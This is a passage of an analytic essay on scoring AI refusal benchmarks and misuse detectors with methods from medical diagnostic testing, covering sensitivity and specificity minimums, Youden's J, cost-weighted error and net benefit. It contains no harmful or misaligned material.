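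Wrong labels cause many of the remaining errors on other kinds of tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined widely used benchmarks on which models had nearly reached the maximum score, and removed or corrected the bad questions. On most of these benchmarks, the majority of the models' supposed errors came from wrong labels or badly written questions. Nearly every model still made genuine mistakes on nearly every cleaned benchmark, so the near-maximum scores had hidden real weaknesses too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images that reviewers or AI judges considered mislabelled.

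Refusal tests may be worse in this respect, since people disagree more about what is harmful than about what a photograph shows. In *CyberDualEval*, two experts disagreed nearly a fifth of the time about whether a request was harmful.

Item response theory can help find wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks to pick out suspicious questions, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious were faulty. Those benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice questions or choices between two replies, one labeled better. On such tests, a wrong label tends to stand out because strong models are marked wrong more often than weak ones.

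This signal could easily fail on a refusal test. Strict models refuse a harmless prompt mislabelled as harmful, just as they refuse the truly harmful ones, so their results on it look normal. It is safer to have experts reread the prompts that the best systems fail on each arm, without seeing the original labels. They should also reread some prompts that every system passes, since a mislabelled prompt that all the models refuse doesn't lower any model's score.

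### Saturated tests as alarms

A saturated arm can still be used to catch a new version that has become much worse, which is how Anthropic uses its easier tests. Catching such a decline requires only a pass mark, and a test on which all good systems score near 100% is well suited to one. This is a fair objection to dropping saturated tests. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation of a valid benchmark can simply mean that models have solved the task.

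A strict pass mark will sometimes fail an acceptable version. Suppose a company requires no misses on 299 different harmful prompts. A version that misses 1% of such prompts will fail 95% of the time, as it should. But a version that misses only 0.1% will also fail about 26% of the time, so the company must either investigate some false alarms or allow a miss or two and accept a weaker guarantee.

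The alarm also has to cover sensitivity itself. If a new version's sensitivity falls from 1.00 to 0.95 while its specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.85, J stays at 0.80. An alarm based only on J would not go off, even though the model now helps with one harmful request in 20. An evaluator can avoid this by requiring a minimum sensitivity and ranking the systems that meet it by specificity. The ranking then explicitly measures over-refusal, so it doesn't show that the top system is better at refusing harmful requests than the others that met the minimum.

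## How clinical studies report and test the two rates separately

Medical researchers who evaluate a diagnostic test often set separate minimums for its sensitivity and specificity, and the test has to reach both. They also publish the two rates side by side, keep them as a pair when they combine studies, and sometimes hold one rate fixed to compare the other. All four have counterparts in refusal tests, though some carry over more easily than others.

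### Reporting the rates and the cases behind them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new diagnostic tests. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), it asks companies to report sensitivity and specificity together, each as a fraction and a percentage with a 95% confidence interval. In the guidance's worked example, a test is positive for 44 of 51 people who have a condition and negative for 168 of 169 who don't. Sensitivity is 86.3% (interval 74.3% to 93.2%) and specificity is 99.4% (96.7% to 99.9%). J is 0.857, but that number alone doesn't show that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 51 people with the condition.

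Many medical journals also endorse a reporting checklist called STARD. The current version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items to report, including the full two-by-two table, the cut-off for a positive result and whether the researchers chose it in advance. Two other items cover how severe the disease was in the people who had it and which other conditions the remaining people had. They are included because sensitivity and specificity change with the patients tested (the spectrum effect). A refusal benchmark that followed these two items would report how many of its harmful prompts state their purpose openly and how many of its harmless ones resemble a harmful request.

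The FDA restricts which results may count as specificity. If a test is meant for people with symptoms, a company should report results from healthy volunteers separately and not call them specificity. Under the same rule, someone evaluating a filter for biology questions would leave the filter's results on recipes and algebra out of the over-refusal rate.

Dropping unclear results biases both rates, so the FDA suggests calculating everything twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once as negative. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in *RefusalBench*, this would mean reporting sensitivities of both 17.0% and about 81%, which is less misleading than reporting either alone.

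The FDA also warns against discrepant resolution, in which researchers recheck only the cases where the new test disagrees with the older method. This misses any cases where the two agree but are both wrong. An evaluator who rereads only the prompts that a model failed makes the same mistake. Each corrected label turns a failure into a success, so the corrections can only raise the model's score. The FDA recommends rechecking at least a sample of the cases where the two methods agree as well.

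STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to AI systems that diagnose disease. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it keeps STARD's principles and adds items on where the data came from, how people labelled them and whether the system was tested on outside data. These items were meant for X-rays and scans, but developers of a refusal benchmark could report the same details about their prompts.

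However, a checklist has a limited effect. Bossuyt and colleagues report that the original STARD of 2003 raised the number of items reported in a typical study by 1.4. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 ultrasound studies and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

### A minimum for each rate

An endpoint is a result that a trial sets out to measure, and the primary endpoint decides whether the trial succeeded. Guidelines recommend making sensitivity and specificity **co-primary endpoints**, as Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf (2025), in *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, explain. The researchers choose a minimum for each rate, Se₀ and Sp₀, before the study, and the test passes only if they can show that

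sensitivity > Se₀ and specificity > Sp₀.

In practice, the lower end of each confidence interval has to lie above the minimum for that rate.

A minimum for sensitivity alone would be nearly pointless for any test with an adjustable threshold, because the maker could reach it by calling more people positive. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Targeted test evaluation* and add that the right minimums depend on what the test is for. Their example is a quick first test with a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.30. Such a test could be very useful even though its J would be only 0.299, because it would spare 30% of healthy people further testing and miss one in 1,000 sick people.

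In practice, the two minimums are often unequal. *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission* reports that a World Health Organization meeting in 2014 asked for at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity in a screening test for tuberculosis. *A diagnostic phase III/IV seamless design to investigate the diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial of a hemorrhage test, with minimums of 80% for sensitivity and 65% for specificity. The trial's designers required higher sensitivity because an undetected hemorrhage is more serious than a false alarm, and because a doctor would examine every patient afterwards anyway.

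Researchers can sometimes calculate the minimum acceptable specificity from a practical limit. Korevaar and colleagues describe a study of rules for deciding which children with a sore throat have a streptococcal infection and need antibiotics. About 35 in 100 of these children have the infection, and the researchers wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children. A rule with a sensitivity of 85% leads to about 30 prescriptions for infected children. That leaves 10 for the 65 who are not infected, so specificity has to be about 85%. None of the rules passed. One had both rates above 85%, but its confidence intervals extended below 85%. An AI company could set a limit for a misuse detector in a similar way. If its service handles a million harmless conversations a day and its staff can review 1,000 false alarms a day, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 0.1%.

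In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the first autonomous AI system that the FDA authorised for diagnosis. The software looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The trial had separate goals for the two rates, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. Among 819 patients, the software met both goals, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

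The interval for sensitivity, however, ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true figure exceeds 85%. This matters for anyone who copies the method, because a system whose true sensitivity is exactly at the minimum will score above it about half the time. The trial also had prespecified limits for inferiority, probably lower, which the results did rule out.

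A trial can make both rates primary endpoints and still define success by only one. *Gallium-68-labeled fibroblast activation protein inhibitor-46 PET* describes a planned study of scans for pancreatic cancer in which sensitivity and specificity are both primary endpoints, but success depends on sensitivity alone. The researchers expected few samples without cancer, so the study would have less power to test specificity.

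### Why two minimums need no correction but more cases

Statisticians usually demand stricter evidence when a trial has several endpoints. If a useless drug has two independent chances to succeed, each with a 2.5% risk of a false positive, the overall risk is nearly 5%. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains that co-primary endpoints don't have this problem, because the drug must succeed on all of them. A second requirement can only make passing harder. Even in the worst case, a system that is perfect on one rate and exactly at the limit on the other passes no more often than it would if only the second rate were tested.

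Requiring a trial to succeed on both endpoints raises the risk of failing a good system. If a trial is large enough to have an 80% chance of success on each endpoint, and the two results are independent, its chance of success on both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. It needs roughly a 90% chance on each to bring that back to about 80%. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the two rates come from different people, and *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* multiplies the two chances in the same way. The FDA refuses to let companies compensate by relaxing the standard for each endpoint, because a trial would then no longer provide good evidence about either.

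Here is how this would work for a refusal test. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests. By the formula for a result with no misses, this takes 299 independent harmful prompts, all of them refused, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. The company can also allow a miss or two without weakening the guarantee, provided that it uses more prompts:

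| Harmful prompts | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 97% |

Suppose the company also wants to show that the model refuses fewer than 5% of harmless requests. If it tests 300 harmless prompts, it can allow up to eight refusals. A model with a true refusal rate of 5% would then pass 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass 85% of the time.

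A good model, with a miss rate of 0.1% and an over-refusal rate of 2%, passes both halves of the smaller test only 63% of the time (0.74 × 0.85). With 628 harmful prompts, it passes both 83% of the time. A model that misses 1% of harmful requests and never refuses a harmless one passes at most 5% of the time, so the company doesn't need to correct for testing two rates.

Repeated replies to one prompt don't count as separate cases, so the 47 dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* are less than a sixth of the number required.

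A correction for multiple testing is necessary when a company tests many models and announces whichever one passes. If 20 models all had a true miss rate of 1% and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would get through 299 prompts without a miss is 64%. Westphal, Zapf and Brannath (2019) developed a correction for this in *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints*. The correction is less severe when the models make similar predictions, because similar models give the company fewer separate chances to pass. In their simulations, testing several promising models in the final study with the correction led to a better final model on average than choosing one beforehand. A developer with several candidate versions of a chat model could do the same.

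### Pooling results as pairs

Medical reviewers often have to combine many studies of the same test. Taking the average of each rate separately can mislead, as three invented studies of one blood test show:

| Cut-off for a positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The plain averages are both 0.80, a worse pair of results than the middle study's. They also don't show that the results differ because the studies used different cut-offs.

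In 2005 Johannes Reitsma and colleagues proposed a **bivariate model** that keeps the two rates together. It converts each rate p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and treats study i as one draw from a two-dimensional bell curve:

(log odds of sensitivityᵢ, log odds of specificityᵢ) ~ N(μ, Σ).

Here μ contains the typical values of the two rates, and Σ describes how much each rate varies between studies and how strongly the two are correlated. The model accounts separately for chance variation within each study. If the three blood-test studies are weighted equally, the typical value is about 0.845 for both rates. The correlation is close to −1, as expected when studies differ in strictness but not in test quality.

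An evaluator could apply the same statistical model to one chat model's results on several two-sided benchmarks. If the chat model's sensitivity is high wherever its specificity is low, the benchmarks probably differ in what makes it cautious or in how they count refusals. If both rates fall together, some benchmarks are harder than others. Averaging J across the benchmarks would not distinguish these cases. But a correlation from three or four benchmarks is very weak evidence, and none can be estimated if the chat model refuses every harmful request in all of them. Definitions of harm also differ between benchmarks, whereas studies of a blood test at least concern the same disease.

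### Comparing one rate at a fixed value of the other

When a test produces a score instead of a yes or no, researchers can set every test's threshold to give the same specificity and then compare sensitivities. This is called comparison at a fixed operating point, and it suits misuse detectors well. Suppose two invented detectors rate conversations from 0 to 100, and an evaluator sets their thresholds to allow the same share of false alarms:

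| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations caught by detector F | Harmful conversations caught by detector G |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 85% | 92% |

F is better for a company that can tolerate a 1% false alarm rate, and G is better for one that can tolerate 10%. G at 10% has the highest J (0.82), but that is irrelevant to a company that would be overwhelmed by so many alarms. Because the comparison holds specificity equal for both detectors, a difference in sensitivity can't be confused with a difference in strictness.

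The threshold is itself an estimate. If an evaluator sets it so that the detector flags 10 of 1,000 harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

A fixed average error rate can also hide a higher rate among some cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studied software that watches gallbladder operations and confirms whether the surgeon can see clearly enough to start clipping. Three experts rated each video, and the majority rating determined whether the view counted as adequate. A standard method set the threshold so that the software would wrongly confirm at most 10% of inadequate views on average. But among the 39 test videos that only one of the three experts had considered adequate, it wrongly confirmed eight, or 21%.

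The software is only part of the cause. Views that divide the experts look more like adequate ones, so under a simple model of how experts vote, the rule that finds the most adequate views at a fixed average error rate also wrongly confirms the most disputed ones. Xiang and colleagues then required the threshold to keep the error rate below 10% among disputed videos as well. This stricter threshold wrongly confirmed only two of the 39, but the share of adequate views it confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%. A misuse detector set to flag 1% of all harmless conversations could likewise flag a far larger share of harmless ones about virology, so an evaluator should check the false-alarm rate on borderline subjects separately.

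Chat models are harder to compare this way because they have no such threshold; a user just gets a refusal or an answer. A developer can make a model stricter through its system prompt, but the effect is hard to predict. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless prompts when told that the user was a credentialed researcher. An evaluator could try many system prompts until two models had the same over-refusal rate, but would then be comparing versions that nobody uses. Separate minimums are more practical for chat models as people encounter them.

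### Composite endpoints in drug trials

A problem similar to one-sided collapse occurs in trials of treatments. A heart drug may be meant to prevent death, heart attacks and strokes, but each is too rare to study alone in a trial of ordinary size. Researchers therefore often use a composite endpoint, which counts the patients who have any of these events.

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the composite is death or admission to hospital, and no patient has both. In the placebo group, 20 patients die and 100 go to hospital. In the drug group, 25 die and 60 go to hospital. The composite falls from 120 to 85, a drop of 29%, even though five more patients die in the drug group, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who reads only the composite figure might believe that the drug saves lives.

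The FDA warns about this situation, in which the treatment mainly affects the least important event. It considers a composite a fair summary when its components have similar importance. It also wants study reports to include the results for every component, even though these don't change whether the composite result is statistically significant. In one of its examples, a kidney trial called RENAAL, 52% of first events were a doubling of creatinine in the blood, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths.

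Two reviews of published trials support the warning. Freemantle and colleagues found in 2003 that trial reports often presented a composite result as if it applied to each component. Ferreira-González and colleagues found in 2007 that in heart trials the components that mattered least to patients tended to have the most events and the largest treatment effects.

A frequent component dominates a composite endpoint because it supplies most of the events, whereas an error rate dominates J because it varies most between systems. The remedy in both cases is to report the components separately, which for a refusal test adds one column to a table.

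### The case for one number

Two separate rates don't always settle which model is better. A leaderboard has to rank models, and a developer choosing among hundreds of saved versions of a model can't debate every pair in which one version misses less and the other refuses less. A single score chosen in advance also prevents a company from advertising whichever rate makes its model look better.

Clinical practice suggests a compromise, which is to require a minimum on one rate and rank the systems that meet it by the other. In *RefusalBench*, requiring models to refuse at least 95% of the plainly harmful prompts would leave eight models. Of these, Grok 4.20 refuses the fewest harmless prompts (3.0%), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (3.8%), and Kimi K2.6 refuses the most (91.5%). The review of tuberculosis screening similarly looks for methods that meet both of the World Health Organization's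 minimums and only then compares their balanced accuracy.

The weakness of this approach is that a small change in the minimum, or in a few replies, can change the ranking. With a limit of 85% instead of 95%, Nemotron 3 Super would qualify and rank above Grok 4.20, because it refuses only 0.4% of the harmless prompts. Nemotron refused 67 of 75 plainly harmful requests and Gemini refused 72, so five more refusals would have put Nemotron in the ranking. If each of the 15 different prompts counts as one case, even a perfect result shows only that a model refuses more than about 82% of such requests, so the test doesn't show that any of the eight models reaches 95%. An evaluator should announce the limit before seeing the results and use enough prompts to test whether models meet it.

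Westphal and colleagues show that the rule with two minimums can itself be written as one number,

min(sensitivity, specificity + Se₀ − Sp₀),

which has to exceed Se₀. With minimums of 0.99 for sensitivity and 0.95 for specificity, a model with rates of 0.995 and 0.97 gets 0.995 and passes, while one with rates of 0.999 and 0.90 gets 0.94 and fails. This works well as a pass mark. As a ranking it would have the usual defect of a minimum, since improving the better of the two adjusted rates does not change the score.

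With either approach, someone still has to decide how much each error matters. They do so when they choose the limits, just as they would when choosing the weights in a score such as net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A person who wants dangerous help can rephrase a request until the model answers, whereas a disease doesn't change its symptoms to evade a test. The calculation behind the 299 prompts also applies to these repeated attempts. If a model's true miss rate is 1% and each attempt is an independent draw from the same kind of requests, someone who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker, who learns from each refusal, may need far fewer. A miss rate below 1% on a fixed set of prompts is therefore good evidence about careless or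 casual misuse but weak evidence about determined attackers. To assess the risk from determined attackers, an evaluator would have to measure how much time and skill a successful attack takes.

The right answer is also better established in medicine than in refusal tests. The FDA reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether someone has the condition. Without one, it recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two methods can agree and both be wrong. The same advice would apply to many refusal tests. The dual-use rate in *RefusalBench*, for example, measures agreement with official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins.

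Doctors disagree too, so the difference is one of degree. In the gallbladder study, one of the three experts dissented on 27% of the training videos that the majority considered inadequate. The FDA accepts a standard constructed by a panel of experts, provided they construct it independently of the new test's results and, if possible, before anyone collects the samples. AI evaluators could use expert panels in the same way. But surgeons who disagree about a video are trying to judge the same anatomy, while people who disagree about whether a model should explain a software flaw may want different policies, and adding more experts won't settle that.

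Clinical researchers can also recruit the kind of patients who will later take the test, which affects the results. The software for diabetic eye disease had a sensitivity of 87.2% in ordinary clinics, while an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. An AI company could sample real conversations for the same reason, but if one request in 1,000 is harmful, it would have to label about 299,000 requests to find 299 harmful ones. Companies will therefore probably keep using prompts written for the test in the harmful arm, even if they take the harmless arm from real use.

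Even a perfect sample of this month's requests may not resemble next year's. People ask a more capable model for different things, and those who misuse it switch methods when the old ones stop working. The system changes too. Abràmoff and colleagues locked their software before the trial began, and the FDA recommends testing the final version of a device, but Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filter within months of the model's release.

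## Weighting the two errors by cost

Let p be the prevalence of harmful requests, m the miss rate and f the over-refusal rate. If a miss costs C_miss and an over-refusal costs C_over, the average cost per request is

expected cost = p · C_miss · m + (1 − p) · C_over · f.

"Cost" here means any harm to anyone, and correct refusals and correct answers cost nothing. Dividing by (1 − p) · C_over doesn't change which system is cheapest, and leaves

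λm + f, where λ = [p/(1 − p)] · (C_miss/C_over).

λ is the number of percentage points of over-refusal that cost as much as one percentage point of misses. Since J = 1 − (m + f), ranking systems by J amounts to ranking them by cost with λ = 1. J is therefore sure to pick the cheaper of any two systems only if

C_miss/C_over = (1 − p)/p.

If half of all requests are harmful, this ratio is 1, so a miss costs the same as an over-refusal. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a miss has to cost 999 times as much. (The same formula gives the 54 false alarms that one missed tornado was worth in Finley's table.)

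### The value judgement inside J

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proved that Youden's index for medical tests treats the two errors as equally undesirable only when prevalence is 50%. Youden had written that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". J gives equal weight to the two error rates, so when one group is smaller, a single error in that group changes J more.

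Smits invented a test with three possible cut-offs and applied it to two groups of 120 people. The disease affected 25% of the first group and 75% of the second. Each cut-off had the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, so the middle one had the highest J in both. Choosing it treats one misclassified patient as equivalent to three misclassified healthy people in the first group, and three misclassified patients as equivalent to one misclassified healthy person in the second. On a measure that weighted the two errors equally, the highest cut-off was best in the first group and the middle one in the second. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist judging a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

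*Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* still uses the older reading of J, describing it as giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives, though it adds that equal weighting rarely suits real needs.

Smits objects to using J by default but accepts that it sometimes makes sense. When a health system screens for a rare disease, a positive result may only send someone to a doctor, so a heavy penalty for misses is reasonable. Similar reasoning applies to a misuse detector that passes flagged conversations to a human reviewer. A refusal is different, because the user loses the answer immediately.

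### Two systems at a prevalence of 0.1%

Suppose system A misses 0.3% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones, while system B misses 0.03% and refuses 5.5%. A has the higher J (0.9470 versus 0.9447). Out of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, A would on average miss 3 and over-refuse 49,950, while B would miss 0.3 and over-refuse 54,945. Choosing B prevents 2.7 misses but adds 4,995 over-refusals, so B is the better choice if one miss is worse than 4,995/2.7 = 1,850 over-refusals.

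This table gives the total cost per million requests, counted in over-refusals, and includes two systems that ignore their input:

| Cost of one miss | A | B | Answer everything | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49,980 | 54,948 | 10,000 | 999,000 |
| 100 | 50,250 | 54,975 | 100,000 | 999,000 |
| 999 | 52,947 | 55,245 | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| 1,850 | 55,500 | 55,500 | 1,850,000 | 999,000 |
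| 10,000 | 79,950 | 57,945 | 10,000,000 | 999,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,049,950 | 354,945 | 1,000,000,000 | 999,000 |

If a miss is less than about 50 times as bad as an over-refusal, answering everything is better than using either system. A is the best option from about 50 to 1,850 times, and B from 1,850 to about 3.1 million. Above that, refusing everything is best. J is the same in every row, so you can't tell from it when a system is worse than having none.

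J measures the largest proportional reduction in cost that a system can achieve, as the row for 999 illustrates. Without either system, the lowest cost a company could reach at that ratio is 999,000. A lowers this to 52,947, a reduction of 94.7%, which is its J. In *Regret graphs, diagnostic uncertainty and youdens index*, Hilden and Glasziou (1996) define regret as the difference between the outcome of the action someone took and that of the best action in hindsight, and show that J is the largest proportional reduction in expected regret that a test can achieve.

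The proof is short in the notation used here. Answering everything costs λ and refusing everything costs 1, so a system reduces the cost of the better of these two by

1 − (λm + f)/min(λ, 1).

This reduction is 1 − λm − f when λ is above 1, and 1 − m − f/λ when λ is below 1. Neither can exceed 1 − m − f, which is J, so J is a system's reduction under the most favorable weighting. When one miss counts as much as 100 over-refusals, for example, A's reduction is only 49.8%.

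### Weighted J and net benefit

The obvious repair is to give the two rates different weights. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarkers selection and combination based on the weighted Youden index*, use

weighted J = 2[w · sensitivity + (1 − w) · specificity] − 1,

which equals J when w is 0.5. They want a higher w for diseases such as pheochromocytoma, a tumour that can have severe consequences if doctors miss it.

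Weighted J ranks systems by expected cost if w = λ/(1 + λ). This w is hard to choose by intuition because it combines cost with prevalence. A weight of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9, which means that a miss counts as much as nine over-refusals at a prevalence of 50%, but as much as 8,991 at 0.1%. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* separates cost from prevalence by using sensitivity + R · specificity, where R is the cost of a false positive divided by the benefit of detecting a case, multiplied by (1 − p)/p. This R equals 1/λ.

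Vickers and Elkin approached the problem from the patient's side in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the threshold probability t, the chance of disease at which someone would opt for treatment. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, explain why t reveals how that person weighs the two errors. If treating a sick person brings a profit P and treating a healthy one a loss L, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease q satisfies

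qP > (1 − q)L.

The two sides are equal at q = t, so L/P = t/(1 − t). **Net benefit** is the share of people whom the test correctly selects for treatment, minus the share whom it selects wrongly multiplied by this ratio:

net benefit = p · sensitivity − (1 − p) · f · t/(1 − t).

For refusals, t/(1 − t) equals C_over/C_miss. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 999 over-refusals would set t at 0.001 and want a model to refuse any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

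J is a special case. If t = p, then (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = p, and

net benefit = p · sensitivity − p · f = p · J.

At any other t, net benefit equals p minus the expected cost divided by C_miss, so the two measures always rank systems the same way. A **decision curve** plots net benefit against t for each test, for treating everyone, and for treating nobody. The table for A and B contains the same comparison in numbers.

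Rousson and Zumbrunn show that a cut-off chosen by J can be a bad choice for someone with a different t. They predicted death from coronary heart disease within 30 years for 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it. The cut-off with the highest J was a predicted risk of 30.6%. As t moved away from 30.6% in either direction, using that cut-off soon became worse than treating everyone or treating nobody.

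### Weights on a nearly saturated arm

A large λ can make a nearly saturated arm affect the score again. The miss rates of A and B differ by 0.27 percentage points and their over-refusal rates by 0.5, so the over-refusal rates determine which has the higher J. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 over-refusals, λ is about 10, and the difference in misses counts as 2.7 points, more than the difference in over-refusals.

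But λ also multiplies sampling error. If an evaluator tests each system on 300 harmful prompts, there is a 37% chance that neither system misses any, and A then appears to have the lower weighted error however heavily misses are weighted. If one miss counts as much as 10,000 over-refusals, the evaluator would need about 5,300 harmful prompts per system to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that B has the lower weighted error, even if the over-refusal rates were known exactly.

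The weighting also magnifies grading mistakes. For *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), reviewers reread 40 replies that the automatic grading had counted as answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. At a ratio of 10,000, each such mistake adds as much to the measured cost as 10,000 over-refusals.

If no system misses anything, as with the four Claude models in *RefusalBench*, the weight multiplies zero and can't change the ranking. The upper limit on the miss rate is the same for all four, so it can't rank them either, but it does show how uncertain their scores are. With no misses in 300 prompts, the limit is 1%, so for λ = 10 and an over-refusal rate of 5%, λm + f could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15.

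Weighting is more informative when the test has found a large difference in misses. In *RefusalBench*, Grok 4.20 has a higher J than Claude Opus 4.5 because its over-refusal rate is 29.9 points lower, while its miss rate is only 18.3 points higher. Opus has the lower weighted error once λ exceeds 29.9/18.3 = 1.63. If 1% of a laboratory's requests are dual-use, a miss must be more than 162 times as bad as an over-refusal for Opus to be the better choice. If Opus's true miss rate were at its upper limit of 6.2%, that threshold would rise to about 245. This uncertainty matters, but a laboratory that put the ratio at 20 would still choose Grok, and one that put it at 2,000 would still choose Opus, provided it agrees that the dual-use prompts should be refused.

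### Guidance from medical AI

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk and rated J and balanced accuracy "inadvisable". They recommend reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises how well a model ranks patients across all cut-offs, and a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve. They also recommend plots of the predicted risks and of how well these match actual outcomes. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps these recommendations.

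Their main example is a model called ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Many doctors recommend advanced surgery when the estimate reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX's estimates were too low on average. The researchers corrected them and applied the 10% threshold again:

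| | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.954 | 0.643 | 0.597 | 0.443 |
| After correction | 0.984 | 0.415 | 0.399 | 0.444 |

The corrected model found about 13 more cancers and recommended about 105 more unnecessary operations. If a missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 13 cancers offset 117 operations, so net benefit hardly changes. J falls by a third, because at a prevalence of 49% it gives a missed cancer barely more weight than an unnecessary operation.

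This example also illustrates their technical objection to J, that a model with wrong probabilities can have a higher expected J than one with correct probabilities unless the threshold equals the prevalence. The objection applies to misuse detectors that output a probability, but has less force for chat models, which refuse or answer without giving one. Their argument that the harm from an error need not be proportional to how rare the condition is applies to both.

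Van Calster and colleagues also criticise minimum requirements for sensitivity or specificity, which diagnostic trials often use. Meeting a minimum of 90% sensitivity, for example, can require very different risk thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, so the same minimum implies different cost ratios in different settings. This criticism is right in theory, but a company that can't agree on a cost ratio may be able to agree on a minimum, and can test whether a model meets it without knowing the prevalence.

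Researchers also disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues, who acknowledge the debate, recommend intervals for most measures but say that using them for net benefit contradicts decision analysis. The argument against them is that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the higher expected benefit, however uncertain that benefit is. But someone evaluating an AI system can often write more prompts before choosing, and an interval helps show whether that is worth doing. When the estimated cost depends on one or two misses, leaving out the interval would hide the result's main weakness.

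Baranovski proposes adapting Youden's J into a "policy Youden index", which scores models on the decisions someone will actually make. In one example, a lender can fund three of ten applicants, five of whom would repay. Model A has a higher AUC than model B (0.80 compared with 0.72), but one of A's top three applicants defaults, while all three of B's repay. The policy index is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. A company whose staff can review only a fixed number of flagged conversations faces the same kind of choice. The index still weights the two rates equally, but Baranovski, citing Smits, is working on a version with a cost ratio.

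*Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* accounts for prevalence differently, by measuring how far a test's positive and negative results can be trusted at each prevalence and presenting this as a curve. The curve would show when most of a detector's alarms are false, but not how much a false alarm matters.

### When nobody knows the costs

All of this assumes that someone can estimate C_miss/C_over, but nobody can do so with confidence for AI misuse, and a precise weight could hide that uncertainty. Most misses probably lead to nothing, while a very few could contribute to a disaster, so the average depends on events that may never have happened. The harms also fall on different people, since over-refusals affect users and misses may affect strangers. Prevalence is uncertain too, because a company can't count the harmful requests it fails to recognise.

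This is a good reason to distrust any single weighted score, but it isn't a reason to prefer J, which sets λ to 1 whether or not anyone thinks that value is right. The ranking depends on cost and prevalence only through λ, so two people who disagree about both can still agree on which system is better. According to Smits, a rough idea of which error is worse is often enough.

Some comparisons don't require a cost ratio. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports that retuning a guardrail reduced harmful prompts answered from 40 of 720 to 27, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 10 of 250. If those rates hold up, the new setting is better at any λ, leaving aside the cost of running it.

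For the rest, an evaluator can show the results over a range of ratios. The ADNEX researchers asked clinicians from several countries for reasonable thresholds and got answers from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, compared with 1.5 at 40%. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one throughout that range, so the clinicians didn't have to agree on a threshold before using it.

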